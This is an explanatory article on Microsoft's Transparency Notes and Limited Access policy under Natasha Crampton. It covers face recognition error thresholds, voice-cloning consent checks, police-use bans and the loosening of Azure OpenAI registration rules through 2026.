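# Natasha Crampton and Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Limited Access policy

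## Why Microsoft restricts and documents its AI services

Microsoft sells artificial intelligence both as finished products, such as its Copilot assistants, and as services that other organisations build into their own software. Since 2019 it has published Transparency Notes, which describe to customers what a service can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it. Its Limited Access policy also requires customers to register and get approval before using certain features it considers risky, such as face recognition.

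Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, has been the main public voice for the Transparency Notes and the Limited Access policy. She is the first person to hold the post, and Asia Tech x Singapore's conference biography, *Natasha Crampton*, says she has held it since 2019. Before that, according to the UN Global Compact, she was lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory group on responsible AI. She still held the post in 2026, when she signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and gave an interview for Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). Her department, the Office of Responsible AI, sets the company's internal rules for AI, reviews its riskier projects and takes part in debates about new laws.

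### Selling AI as a building block

Microsoft normally runs the models behind these services in its own data centres and does not give customers a copy. The customer's own program sends data to the model and receives an answer through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to call another. Microsoft controls the model, but the customer decides how to use the answer, for example to unlock an office door or to identify a protester in a crowd.

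That division matters because the harm usually depends on the use. *Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft policy paper, argued that in many cases nobody can identify or test for an AI system's effects on particular groups until someone has put it into a specific application. It concluded that supplier and customer share the responsibility, and that a supplier should pass on what it knows. A supplier can influence its customers' applications in roughly two ways. It can inform customers, as Microsoft does through Transparency Notes, or limit who they are and what they build, as it does through Limited Access.

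Three services sold through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, appear repeatedly in this history. Azure Face compares faces in two ways that carry quite different risks. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, while identification searches for a face among many enrolled people. Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic voice that closely resembles a particular speaker's. Azure OpenAI, now part of the platform Microsoft Foundry, lets customers build on OpenAI's general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, without hosting the models themselves.

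### The argument of June 2022

Crampton set out her reasons in a June 2022 post on the Microsoft blog, *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*. The post accompanied the release of the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. Microsoft had launched the first version in autumn 2019, only for its own staff.

Crampton wrote that AI was becoming part of people's lives and yet "our laws are lagging behind". Governments were beginning to act, but she argued that Microsoft had a responsibility to act as well. She also thought the high-level principles then common in the industry gave engineers little guidance on what to do. The Standard therefore breaks a principle such as accountability into goals, and each goal into steps that a product team must take.

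Crampton drew the rest of her case from Microsoft's own products, including its speech-to-text technology. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Crampton conceded that Microsoft's testing before release had not properly accounted for the variety of people's speech. The company then hired a sociolinguist and began collecting more varied data.

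The episode matters for documentation because a company cannot warn customers about a weakness it has not measured. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) requires teams to tell customers about groups for whom a system may perform worse, and to publish a Transparency Note for every platform service that outside customers can use. Crampton described the notes as a way to give customers the knowledge they need to deploy "building block technologies" responsibly.

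Crampton's argument for restricting access came from Custom Neural Voice, a service that can copy a voice almost perfectly. AT&T had used it to let shoppers talk with Bugs Bunny in a store, and the insurer Progressive had used it to let customers talk online with Flo, its advertising character. Microsoft later added "voice banking", in which people at risk of losing their voice record it so that a synthetic version can replace it. But people can also use the service to impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners.

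Microsoft put the service through its Sensitive Uses review, an internal procedure for high-risk projects, and adopted what Crampton's post describes as a layered set of controls. It restricted which customers could have the service, defined acceptable uses in advance in a Transparency Note and a code of conduct, and built in technical checks meant to ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. These controls partly make up for each other's gaps, since a customer who gets through registration with a false story still has to pass the check on the speaker.

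Crampton then applied the same approach to face recognition. Microsoft would limit those services to partners and managed customers (those who work directly with a Microsoft account team), approve only predefined uses, and add technical controls. The two cases are less alike than she made them sound. The person most at risk from a synthetic voice is the speaker, and the software can require the speaker to take part. But a person whose face turns up in a search of a crowd may never learn that the search took place, so preventing misuse of face identification depends much more on choosing the right customers and uses. Crampton also wrote that the voice controls had "helped protect against misuse", but gave no figures.

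### The Sensitive Uses review

The review that produced these controls began under the Aether Committee in 2018 and moved to the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Microsoft staff must report a project when its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria, which Microsoft illustrated in 2026 with examples:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
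- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory.
- It could restrict or undermine human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that might deter people from assembling.

After staff report a project, a team in Crampton's office reviews it with the people building it. Especially novel or high-impact cases go to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights. The team then issues requirements specific to that project, in addition to the Standard's ordinary ones. Microsoft sometimes turns a project down. For example, it declined to supply a California police department with real-time face recognition for body-worn and dashboard cameras, partly because the technology would have had to work in uncontrolled conditions and partly because the company thought that laws should come first.

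The caseload has grown a lot. Microsoft counted just over 600 cases between July 2019 and May 2023, with almost 150 in the last eleven months, or about 14 a month. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 in the final year, or about 38 a month. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some autonomy) or similar features, and nearly 30% were custom systems built for particular customers. These are counts of how often staff submitted cases, not of how often the procedure changed or stopped a project.

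The scope of the procedure helps to explain Limited Access. A review starts when Microsoft's own staff are involved in developing or deploying a system. They are involved in building Azure Face, but not necessarily in the applications that customers build on it. According to Microsoft, Limited Access itself came out of the Sensitive Uses process. Customers who apply must disclose how they intend to use the service, and that use must match one the company has already judged acceptable.

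### Withdrawing emotion inference

Microsoft judged that vetting customers was not enough for one group of features. In the same 2022 post, Crampton announced that the company would retire the Azure Face features that inferred people's emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup from their faces.

Crampton gave specific reasons for the decision on emotion inference. Experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on the definition of "emotions" and to heightened privacy concerns. They also doubted that inferences from facial expressions generalize across uses, regions and demographic groups. Crampton tied the decision to the Standard's "fit for purpose" goal, which requires a team to show that a system is a valid solution to the problem it claims to solve. If evidence later counts against an intended use, the team must stop promoting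 that use, fix the gap or discontinue the system. The objection to voice cloning is different. Custom Neural Voice is dangerous because it works, and Microsoft can reduce that danger by selecting customers carefully, but selecting customers can't make an invalid measurement valid.

The validity argument does not apply to every attribute on the list, since some, such as having a beard, are clearly defined. In a companion post for developers on the Azure blog, Microsoft gave a broader reason for the change, saying that open access to predictions of sensitive attributes would make it easier to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access to the features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Anyone could still detect faces, head pose, image blur and glasses without applying for access.

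Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab was only partly impressed. In *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, McStay (2022) pointed out that Crampton had ruled out only "open-ended API access", and that the retirement applied only to Azure Face. He thought her promise to analyse carefully every system that purports to infer emotion was much weaker than a promise to stop. He wondered whether Microsoft had taken an easy win by dropping a faulty product that was hurting its reputation. As evidence of the company's continuing interest, he cited a 2020 patent for scoring meetings using facial expressions and physiological states, among other data, and a tool that picks out expressive audience members for the speaker in a video call. He wanted the whole company to stop processing data about emotion, with a possible exception for showing a user's expression on an avatar without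 labelling or recording it.

McStay was right about the wording, as the Azure post confirms. Microsoft said it would keep using the retired capabilities in "controlled accessibility scenarios", in applications such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. If science cannot support reading emotion from a face, it cannot support it in Seeing AI either. But Microsoft designs that app and can decide how to present a guess about a face, whereas an open API gives the same guess to anyone for any purpose. The exception therefore makes sense on the building-block argument and much less on the scientific one, which suggests that control over the final use mattered at least as much to the decision as the validity of the measurement. The patent is weaker evidence for McStay's suspicion, because companies patent many things they never sell.

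### How the reasoning changed after 2022

General-purpose language models made the approach of 2022 harder to apply. A company can list the acceptable reasons for using a voice-cloning service, which does one thing, but a model like GPT-4 writes, summarises, translates and programs. In the trade magazine *Technology Record*, Chambers reported Crampton's account of how Microsoft prepared for such a model. When a new model arrived from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, Microsoft first assembled a group of people to probe it in its raw state and find out what it could and could not do. Microsoft then used the results to guide its choice of safeguards.

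In the following year's policy debate, the idea closest to Limited Access came from Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. His foreword to *Governing AI* borrowed the "know your customer" rule from banking, which requires institutions to verify their clients' identities, establish their risk profiles and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Smith proposed three such duties for AI under the label KY3C. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud on which the models run. The company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who is using the model, for instance where sensitive uses are involved. And the public should be able to tell from a label when AI has produced a piece of content. The customer duty would make something like Microsoft's own registration policy a legal obligation for its competitors too. Crampton's named contribution to the blueprint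 series is a question-and-answer piece in the UK edition, *Governing AI*.

By 2025 Crampton's original premise no longer held in Europe, where the EU's AI Act was starting to take effect. On 15 January that year she published Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*, in which she promised to help customers both innovate with AI and comply with the Act. According to *Azure Updates*, a news summary from MSDynamicsWorld.com, she said that Microsoft would keep publishing documentation, update its contracts and add to its list of restricted uses. The measures that had stood in for missing law in 2022 were now meant to help customers obey the Act.

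By July 2026, the customers Crampton had in mind included countries. She told Euronews that "AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone". Allen (2026) summarised her position in *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI*, writing that states should use the best global technology while keeping control over how they deploy, govern and use it, and that poorer countries must not end up on the wrong side of an AI divide. Allen also called this a clever position for Microsoft, because it tells governments they can buy from the company without giving up sovereignty. The position is in slight tension with Limited Access, under which Microsoft keeps a say in what customers may do with a service.

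In her foreword to the 2026 report, Crampton wrote that trust in AI is "not a given" and that Microsoft governs the technology so that customers can use it with "justified confidence". She called responsible AI a continuous discipline and presented a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard as the way to keep up with fast-moving capabilities. Microsoft had already added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025. The new standard separates the duties of developing AI from those of deploying it, and distinguishes models, platform services and applications. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain scenarios, so the company can change them without rewriting the whole standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of especially strict measures for systems with the strongest cyber capabilities. The foreword does not mention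 Limited Access.

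## What a Transparency Note tells customers

The note for Azure Face is a good main example because face matching is simple enough to explain in a few pages and Microsoft has greatly revised its explanation since the first version in March 2019. The current text covers several web pages, including the note itself and a companion page on accuracy. Microsoft addresses it to people building their own systems and suggests that they share it with anyone who will use or be affected by them.

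### How face matching works

The service first finds any faces in an image and returns the position of each one. To recognise a person, it converts the face into a template, a numerical representation that Microsoft says cannot be turned back into the picture. The customer enrols people in advance by supplying pictures of them. When a new picture arrives, the service makes a template from it, compares that with the enrolled templates and gives each comparison a score from 0 to 1.

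Verification needs only one such comparison, while identification needs one for every person enrolled. A separate function, liveness detection, checks that the camera is pointed at a real person rather than a photograph.

The score only measures how similar the templates are. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person. The customer has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

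### Suitable and unsuitable uses

Microsoft lists six approved uses for companies and eight for governments and international organisations, and customers who apply for access must choose from them. For example, a company may verify people who open accounts, or use identification to let staff into a building or to spot users it has blocked. A government may also search for missing people, or help prosecute or defend a suspect who is already in custody.

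The warnings vary in strength. Microsoft prohibits use by or for state and local police in the United States. It also bars police anywhere from running real-time recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. It tells customers to "avoid" a longer list of uses, such as persistent tracking, inferring emotions, and any setting where people can't refuse enrolment or where there is no human check or fallback method. For schools, homes for older adults, healthcare decisions and public spaces, Microsoft asks only for careful consideration.

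Microsoft's advice against compulsory enrolment does not fit perfectly with its approved uses. It approves searching for people on a company's blocklist, who did not volunteer to be there. Customers have to work out for themselves how to reconcile the two.

### Thresholds and errors

Microsoft's companion page, *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, explains two kinds of error. In a false positive, the system matches a stranger to someone enrolled or confuses one enrolled person with another. In a false negative, it fails to recognise someone who is enrolled. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

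Which error matters more depends on the application. Microsoft advises a banking app to set a high threshold, because a wrong match could let a thief into an account. It also advises the app to send a code by phone to customers the system fails to recognise. A photo gallery can use a low threshold, since its owner will ignore pictures of the wrong person.

At the default threshold of 0.5, Microsoft expects one false positive per 100,000 comparisons. At 0.4 it expects one per 10,000, and each further step of 0.1 changes the rate by a factor of ten. These rates apply to a single comparison, so a customer searching a long list is much more likely to get a false positive.

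For example, a stadium might have a blocklist of 1,000 people and set the threshold at 0.4. The system compares each visitor with all 1,000 faces. If the errors are independent, the chance that a visitor who is not on the list is wrongly matched at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for a crowd of 20,000 visitors, none of them on the list.

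| Threshold | Expected false positives per comparison | Chance of a wrong match against 1,000 faces | Visitors wrongly flagged out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 12,600 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | about 200 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 20 |

Based on these false positive rates alone, the stadium would prefer 0.6. Microsoft publishes no false negative rates, so the stadium would have to measure for itself how many blocked people would walk in unnoticed at that setting.

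The published rates also need some caution. Microsoft calls them theoretical and bases them on a dataset for a model called recognition_03, though it generally tells customers to use the latest model and recommends the newer recognition_04 for people wearing masks. By default, the service runs the oldest model to stay compatible with existing software.

Much of the rest of the page covers problems with pictures. Microsoft recommends faces of at least 200 by 200 pixels, turned no more than 35 degrees away from the camera. Poor lighting, blur, scarves, a shaved-off beard or the passing of many years can all cause errors, and twins and close relatives are hard to tell apart. The customer has to decide who reviews a doubtful match, what happens to people whom the system repeatedly rejects, and whether verification would be enough instead of identification. Microsoft recommends verification for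 secure access to buildings, although it also approves identification for touchless entry.

### Error rates for different groups

Microsoft gives no error rates by sex, race or skin tone. It warns that recognition is generally less accurate for children, and says in the note that it has not heavily tested the service on people under 18 or over 65. To find other differences, it advises customers to collect labelled pictures of the people who will use their system and check whether errors are more common for some groups. It supplies sample code for doing this with face verification.

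Microsoft's reason is that Face is a building block whose accuracy depends on the customer's cameras, lighting and users. That is a fair reason not to promise an overall accuracy figure, but a weaker one for leaving out comparisons between groups. Microsoft already publishes theoretical false positive rates with a warning that real ones may vary, and it could publish the same rates for each group with the same warning. Leaving them out also seems inconsistent with the disclosure rule in its Responsible AI Standard.

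Customers will also struggle to measure a group's rate of wrong matches themselves. Suppose an employer has one picture of each of 100 staff from a particular group. Comparing every picture with every other gives 4,950 pairs. At the default threshold, the employer should expect 0.05 wrong matches, or about 0.5 if the true rate for that group were ten times higher. Even at the higher rate, the test would probably find no wrong matches, and the employer might conclude that the system was fair. Microsoft is far better placed to run a large enough test.

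### What changed after 2019

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* of 29 March 2019 was ten pages long. It explained templates, thresholds and the two kinds of error much as today's does, and it already included the banking and photo examples. It mentioned a default threshold without giving its value, and it contained no false positive rates. It also left out the age and gender prediction features that the service then offered, so a customer who relied on the note would have learned nothing about the limits of those predictions.

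The largest addition is the list of approved uses. In its 2019 note, Microsoft explained how to use face recognition well and pointed customers to its general principles, but did not restrict them to particular uses. The prohibitions on police use and the advice against inferring emotion, gender identity or age are also new. The older service had no defence against someone holding up a photograph, which Microsoft considered a minor problem wherever a person was watching. Microsoft has since added liveness detection to catch such attacks, and reports that an outside laboratory, iBeta, has validated it against an international standard.

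The current note lacks some useful advice that was in the 2019 version. In 2019, Microsoft told customers to train the staff who make the final decision on a match, and to check whether those staff judge correctly or introduce bias of their own. The current note and its accuracy page still recommend human review, but neither has an equivalent passage. They also omit the suggestion to enrol several pictures of each person and the reminder that asking people to remove religious headwear may be impermissible.

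In 2019 Microsoft "strongly" recommended that private companies give people conspicuous notice and obtain their consent. The current note makes customers responsible for notice, consent and deletion of biometric data, but only as data protection law requires. This requirement is firmer than the 2019 recommendation where the law is strict, but it covers less where no such law exists.

### A note for a model without a fixed purpose

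By April 2026, the note for Azure OpenAI covered models from GPT-3 to the GPT-5 series, including some that transcribe speech, make images or operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. Microsoft lists intended uses such as summarising documents, writing code and answering questions from a company's own files, but says the list is incomplete. For more detail on several of the models, it refers readers to OpenAI's own documents.

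Many of the intended uses are limited in scope. For instance, a writing assistant should stick to business content or predefined topics, and a chatbot to "scoped questions". These limits make a general-purpose model a little more like Face, a service whose uses Microsoft can list. But the customer still has no single number, like the match threshold, that trades one kind of error for another. A wrong answer about a contract is a different failure from a wrong answer about a medicine, and the customer has to test for each in its own application.

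The note also gives more detail about GPT-3's training data than about GPT-4's. Microsoft reports that a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, made up 60% of GPT-3's weighted training data. For the much more capable GPT-4, Microsoft says only that OpenAI used publicly available data and data it had licensed.

### From notes to cards

In its annual transparency reports, Microsoft counted 33 Transparency Notes in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2026 it began publishing similar information as application cards, which cover finished products, and platform cards, which cover the services customers build on. It issued 20 of these cards between January and the publication of that year's report.

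Microsoft says the cards cover a technology's behaviour, capabilities, limitations, safety components and governance. The Face note already covered the first three. The other two add detail about Microsoft's own part in making a product safe, and the company says the cards are meant to clarify which tasks are its responsibility and which are the customer's. It attributes the new templates to changing regulation, research by partners and customers' interest in more concrete guidance.

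The changeover was far from complete by mid-2026. Microsoft still called the Azure OpenAI document a transparency note in April, and the Face document in June. In the Face note's definition of face detection, Microsoft wrote that the service could return a numerical label for each face "for the purpose of", followed by the unfilled placeholder "insert purpose". The slip is harmless, but it suggests that nobody read the page very carefully before publishing it.

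### Whether developers read and use documentation

Most research on AI documentation is about model cards, which are short, standard descriptions that developers publish with their models. The findings may also apply to Transparency Notes, but none of the studies below tested whether Microsoft's customers read the notes or built safer systems because of them.

In the most recent study, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. Among the builders, who most resemble Microsoft's customers, 76% knew of model cards, compared with 32% of the users. That is encouraging for documents aimed at developers, but people who know that model cards exist may not read one before a launch.

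The survey also offers some support for what Microsoft puts in its notes. Builders were asked which three kinds of information would help them most in different scenarios. Only 15% picked limits on what a system should be used for when the scenario was a low-stakes task, but 38% did when they had to choose between models for a product. Builders apparently want this information around the time a Transparency Note could supply it. But the scenarios were imagined, and even when choosing between models, more builders picked explanations of an output or signs of the system's confidence in it.

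Studies of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, are less encouraging about the documents themselves. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards and found that most heavily downloaded models had one, but that the cards varied a lot in how informative they were. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that detailed cards attract developers, but it doesn't show whether developers heed the warnings in them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) concluded that documentation on the site either failed to meet users' needs or was not adequately enforced. Microsoft has an advantage because its internal rules make its notes compulsory. Its customers also depend more on the notes, because they cannot download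 the model behind Azure Face and inspect it.

Documentation might help even if few customers read it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. One benefit they identified is that writing the document can make developers think about risks and change what they build. For example, a team that has to describe how its system performs for older people may realize it never tested this. But they also found that companies often give staff too little time and reward for the work, and don't fit it well into staff's daily routines.

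Microsoft paid for some of the research behind *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded playbook for managers from the University of California, Berkeley. The playbook presents Transparency Notes as a good example of tailoring information to different readers. It doesn't test the notes, and three Microsoft employees gave feedback on drafts, so its praise is not independent evidence that the notes work. It also misreports a survey finding, saying that only 32% of users had ever accessed a model card when the figure was for awareness. More usefully for Microsoft's customers, the playbook warns that citing a supplier's documentation can give a false sense of coverage, so they should also document how their own system uses the model.

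The best-known outside rating in this area, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, does not assess the notes either. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024) assessed the company on Phi-2, a small language model. Microsoft received a point for data size, for example, because it had disclosed that the training data came to 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It scored 62 out of 100 for Phi-2, slightly above that year's average of 58.

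The average then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but that edition added new indicators and companies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covered 13 companies. Microsoft was not one of them, but OpenAI was included with its model o3, which Microsoft also sells through Azure. Azure customers who use o3 can look up how much OpenAI disclosed about the model, but not how well Microsoft documented the service around it.

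## How Limited Access works and how its rules changed

Customers can't use a Limited Access feature until Microsoft approves their application, whereas they can ignore a Transparency Note. Microsoft has required this approval for custom voices since 2021 and for face recognition since 2022, but has mostly dropped the requirement for OpenAI's models.

### One application from start to finish

A bank might want to use Azure Face to check that people opening accounts online match the photos on their identity documents. Each restricted service has its own registration form, so the bank fills in the one for Face, using a company email address because Microsoft rejects applications from personal ones. It then picks its intended use from a fixed list. If the use isn't listed, the bank can suggest it through a feedback form but can't use the feature for that purpose.

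The bank must also be a managed customer, meaning one with a Microsoft account team. Other companies may fill in the same form, and Microsoft may contact them about joining an eligibility programme, but it does not accept requests to become a managed customer. The requirement means Microsoft already knows something about the applicant and has staff in regular contact with it. But it depends on a commercial relationship rather than the safety of the planned use, so a careless corporation can meet it when a careful start-up cannot.

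Microsoft aims to reply within 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews take longer. If it approves the application, it opens the feature to the bank's Azure subscription. The bank can then download the software for liveness detection, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*. When the bank sets up Face in the Azure portal, it has to agree that the service won't be used by or for a US police department and confirm that it has reviewed the responsible AI documentation.

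The bank's duties continue after approval. Microsoft's Product Terms, its standard contract for cloud customers, limit each customer to the uses on its registration form and bind it to any commitments it made there. So the bank could not start using Face to spot blocked customers in its branches. If Microsoft asks the bank to re-verify its information, the bank must answer within 10 business days. It has 30 business days to supply any further evidence Microsoft requests. A customer that stops meeting the eligibility criteria normally gets 12 months' notice before losing access, but if a customer breaks the terms, Microsoft can suspend it without notice.

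Microsoft can check some of this itself. It knows whether the bank is a managed customer, and the form offers only acceptable uses. But the bank only declares how it will use the service, and re-verification can be another declaration, since Microsoft allows customers to answer through a self-certification tool. The software can refuse a subscription that lacks approval, but a request to compare two faces doesn't show how the bank will use the result.

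### Synthetic voices

Custom Neural Voice went on general sale in February 2021, but only to customers whose applications Microsoft had approved. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft reviewed each proposed use and made customers accept a code of conduct. Customers also had to tell listeners that a voice was synthetic wherever this wasn't obvious.

Microsoft's most demanding check was on the speaker. The voice actor had to record a statement that they understood the technology and knew the customer was having a voice made. Software compared this statement with the training recordings, and the customer could not begin creating the voice until the two matched. Someone using a stranger's speeches from the internet would therefore have needed that stranger to record the statement.

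When Microsoft updated its access rules in June 2022, it asked customers who already had Custom Neural Voice, including those approved in 2021, to register again and gave them until 30 June 2023 to get a new approval.

By April 2024 the rules also covered avatars, which are synthetic images of a person speaking, and personal voice, which lets an app's users copy their own voices. Personal voice is harder to control because Microsoft vets the company that makes the app, not the people who use it. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* makes the app's maker responsible for many of the controls. Users must have accounts, agree to copy only their own voices and record a script inside the app. The script must change each time so that nobody can play an old recording of someone else. The maker must also build in technical limits that keep the voice within the uses and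 types of output Microsoft has approved.

The code prohibits customers from simulating the voice or image of a politician or government official, even with that person's consent.

In the Product Terms of December 2026, Microsoft still requires explicit written permission from the speaker. It reserves the right to demand the recorded statement and to compare voices, but it is not obliged to make the comparison, which is its best check. This is not evidence that Microsoft skips the comparison. Microsoft also keeps a copy of each synthetic voice, which it may use to investigate suspected violations.

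### Face recognition

Microsoft sold Azure Face openly before restricting it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) announced that from 21 June 2022 new customers would need approval to use face verification and identification. The same applied to celebrity recognition in the image-analysis service Computer Vision, and to celebrity recognition and face identification in Video Indexer. Existing customers could continue without approval until 30 June 2023.

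Microsoft has since described the restriction more broadly. By July 2025 it had added the face ID to the restricted features. This is a label that Face gives each detected face so that later operations can match it, and without it a customer can detect faces but can't compare them. In its May 2026 overview, Microsoft described the whole Face service as available only to managed customers and partners, and the December 2026 terms restrict Face without naming particular features. It is no longer clear whether a company that only wants to blur faces in a video needs approval.

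Microsoft has slightly relaxed its rules on facial attributes. In 2022 it announced that it would retire seven features, but the May 2026 overview describes only two of them, emotion and gender, as retired. The other five, including age and smile, are "limited", and customers with a responsible use for them can email the Face team.

Approved customers must also follow Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*. Under the version in force in September 2024, they must provide meaningful human oversight, limit the system's inputs and outputs, and give people a way to send feedback. They may not infer anyone's gender, or their emotional state from facial expressions. In the Transparency Note, Microsoft only tells customers to avoid inferring emotion, so someone who read the note without the code could mistake a binding rule for advice.

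### Police use

Microsoft limited police use before it introduced the registration rules for Face. On 11 June 2020 it announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until strong regulation, grounded in human rights, was in force. The 2024 code and the December 2026 Product Terms both ban use by or for these departments without mentioning that condition, but Microsoft repeated it in its May 2026 overview, so the ban may not be permanent. Under the Product Terms, a breach can lead to immediate suspension.

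The ban does not clearly extend to federal agencies, because the code and the Product Terms refer to a "police department" and the Transparency Note refers to state and local police.

Microsoft's worldwide rule is narrower, barring only real-time recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. A police force outside the United States could therefore still search recorded images if its purpose was on the approved list. The code separately forbids ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of people without their valid consent.

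### Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI has changed the most. Microsoft introduced it as a preview in 2021 and made it generally available in January 2023. *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (Mackie, 2023) reports that developers still had to apply and describe their intended use before they could start.

By July 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted the models to approved enterprise customers and partners, with access at Microsoft's "sole discretion". Customers had to attest to every use, choosing from a list that depended on the model. A company that had registered to summarise documents had to submit another form before it could add a chatbot.

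Microsoft seems to have dropped this general requirement between July 2024 and February 2025. On 20 July 2024, a user reported on Microsoft's support forum that one form had closed and that an attempt to set up the service still failed (shitrit, 2024, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*). On 16 February 2025, another user asked there whether the form had gone (Efff dd, 2025, *OpenAI per Subscription*), and a volunteer moderator replied that customers no longer needed it. The volunteer did not speak for Microsoft, but the company's release notes support the answer. In August 2025, Microsoft wrote in them that three of its four new GPT-5 models did not require registration, so the service as a whole no longer required it.

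Other Microsoft pages still described the old rules. In July 2025 the general policy page listed Azure OpenAI among the restricted services, but it also gave existing customers until June 2023 to register, so Microsoft had clearly not kept it up to date. In December 2025, an answer in Microsoft's *Data and Privacy* still told customers to attest to each new use.

The separate cloud for the US government looks more like a real exception. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* required customers to register every use and permitted only the uses listed on the form.

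By June 2026, Microsoft said that all Azure customers were eligible for the models it sells and could use them for anything consistent with the Product Terms and the code of conduct. In 2024, customers had been limited to the uses they had registered. Under the new rule, they have to register only to use a model Microsoft has designated as Limited Access, or to change a model's Guardrails or abuse monitoring.

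Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services has become more important as a result. In June 2026, Microsoft extended it to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, including other companies' models, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the software licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

### Registration for particular models

While Microsoft was opening the service as a whole, it restricted some of the new models, starting with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* records that o1-preview and o1-mini required registration from September 2024, and the full o1 from December.

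Microsoft removed the registration requirement for o1 and o3-mini from its documentation on 8 March 2025, according to autotaker's *Diff Insight Report* (2025), an automated record of edits to those pages. But in September, Bedhiafi (2025), another volunteer moderator on the forum, told an applicant that o1 still required registration and that only customers with an Enterprise Agreement (a type of volume contract) were eligible.

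GPT-5 followed a similar course. In August 2025 Microsoft required registration for the main model but not for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano or GPT-5-chat. In September it added GPT-5-codex, a version for programming, and automatically admitted customers it had already approved for GPT-5. By June 2026 an answer on Microsoft's forum described the main GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 models as available without restricted access.

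The restriction on computer-use-preview, an experimental model that can operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, has lasted longer. When the model became available in March 2025, even customers with access to other restricted models had to apply again, and Microsoft still required registration in May 2026. By then, Microsoft also listed computer use as a feature of the much newer GPT-5.5, which did not require registration. Customers without approval for the experimental model could therefore get the same kind of ability from a more capable one.

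It is unclear which models remained restricted in late 2026. In the December Product Terms, Microsoft refers to models "designated as Limited Access" without naming them, so customers have to check each model's documentation. The clearest candidate is computer-use-preview. The status of OpenAI's image generators is less certain. Microsoft told customers to apply for GPT-image-1 in April 2025, for its smaller version in October and for GPT-image-1.5 in December. Those instructions were still in the release notes in May 2026, but so was an outdated instruction to apply for o1.

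### Changing Guardrails or abuse monitoring

Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the Guardrails act on it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the Guardrails partly or fully off, and Microsoft considers only managed customers and members of an eligible programme. A company that moderates violent posts, for example, might apply because the standard filters block the material it needs to analyse.

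To monitor for abuse, Microsoft temporarily stores what customers send to a model and what comes back, and authorised employees may look at material that its automated systems have flagged. A law firm might want to switch this off to keep its clients' documents from human reviewers. If Microsoft approves, it no longer has the contractual right to store and review the content, as long as the firm meets the conditions. Microsoft warns that it may set stricter criteria for some advanced models.

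The rules for turning off content filters and misuse monitoring have barely loosened since July 2024, when only managed customers could apply. Microsoft has reason to keep them, because it no longer asks most customers what they plan to do with a model and so depends more on filters and monitoring to catch misuse. Customers approved to turn these off can now do more harm unnoticed, and what they wrote on the application form matters more.

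### The list in 2025 and 2026

The table compares the general policy page of July 2025 with the Product Terms of December 2026. Parts of the policy page were out of date, including its entry for Azure OpenAI.

| Service | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom voice | Restricted (Pro features) | Restricted |
| Custom avatar | Restricted | Restricted |
| Speaker Recognition | Restricted | Not listed |
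| Face | Restricted (verification, identification and face ID) | Restricted |
| Celebrity recognition in images | Restricted | Restricted |
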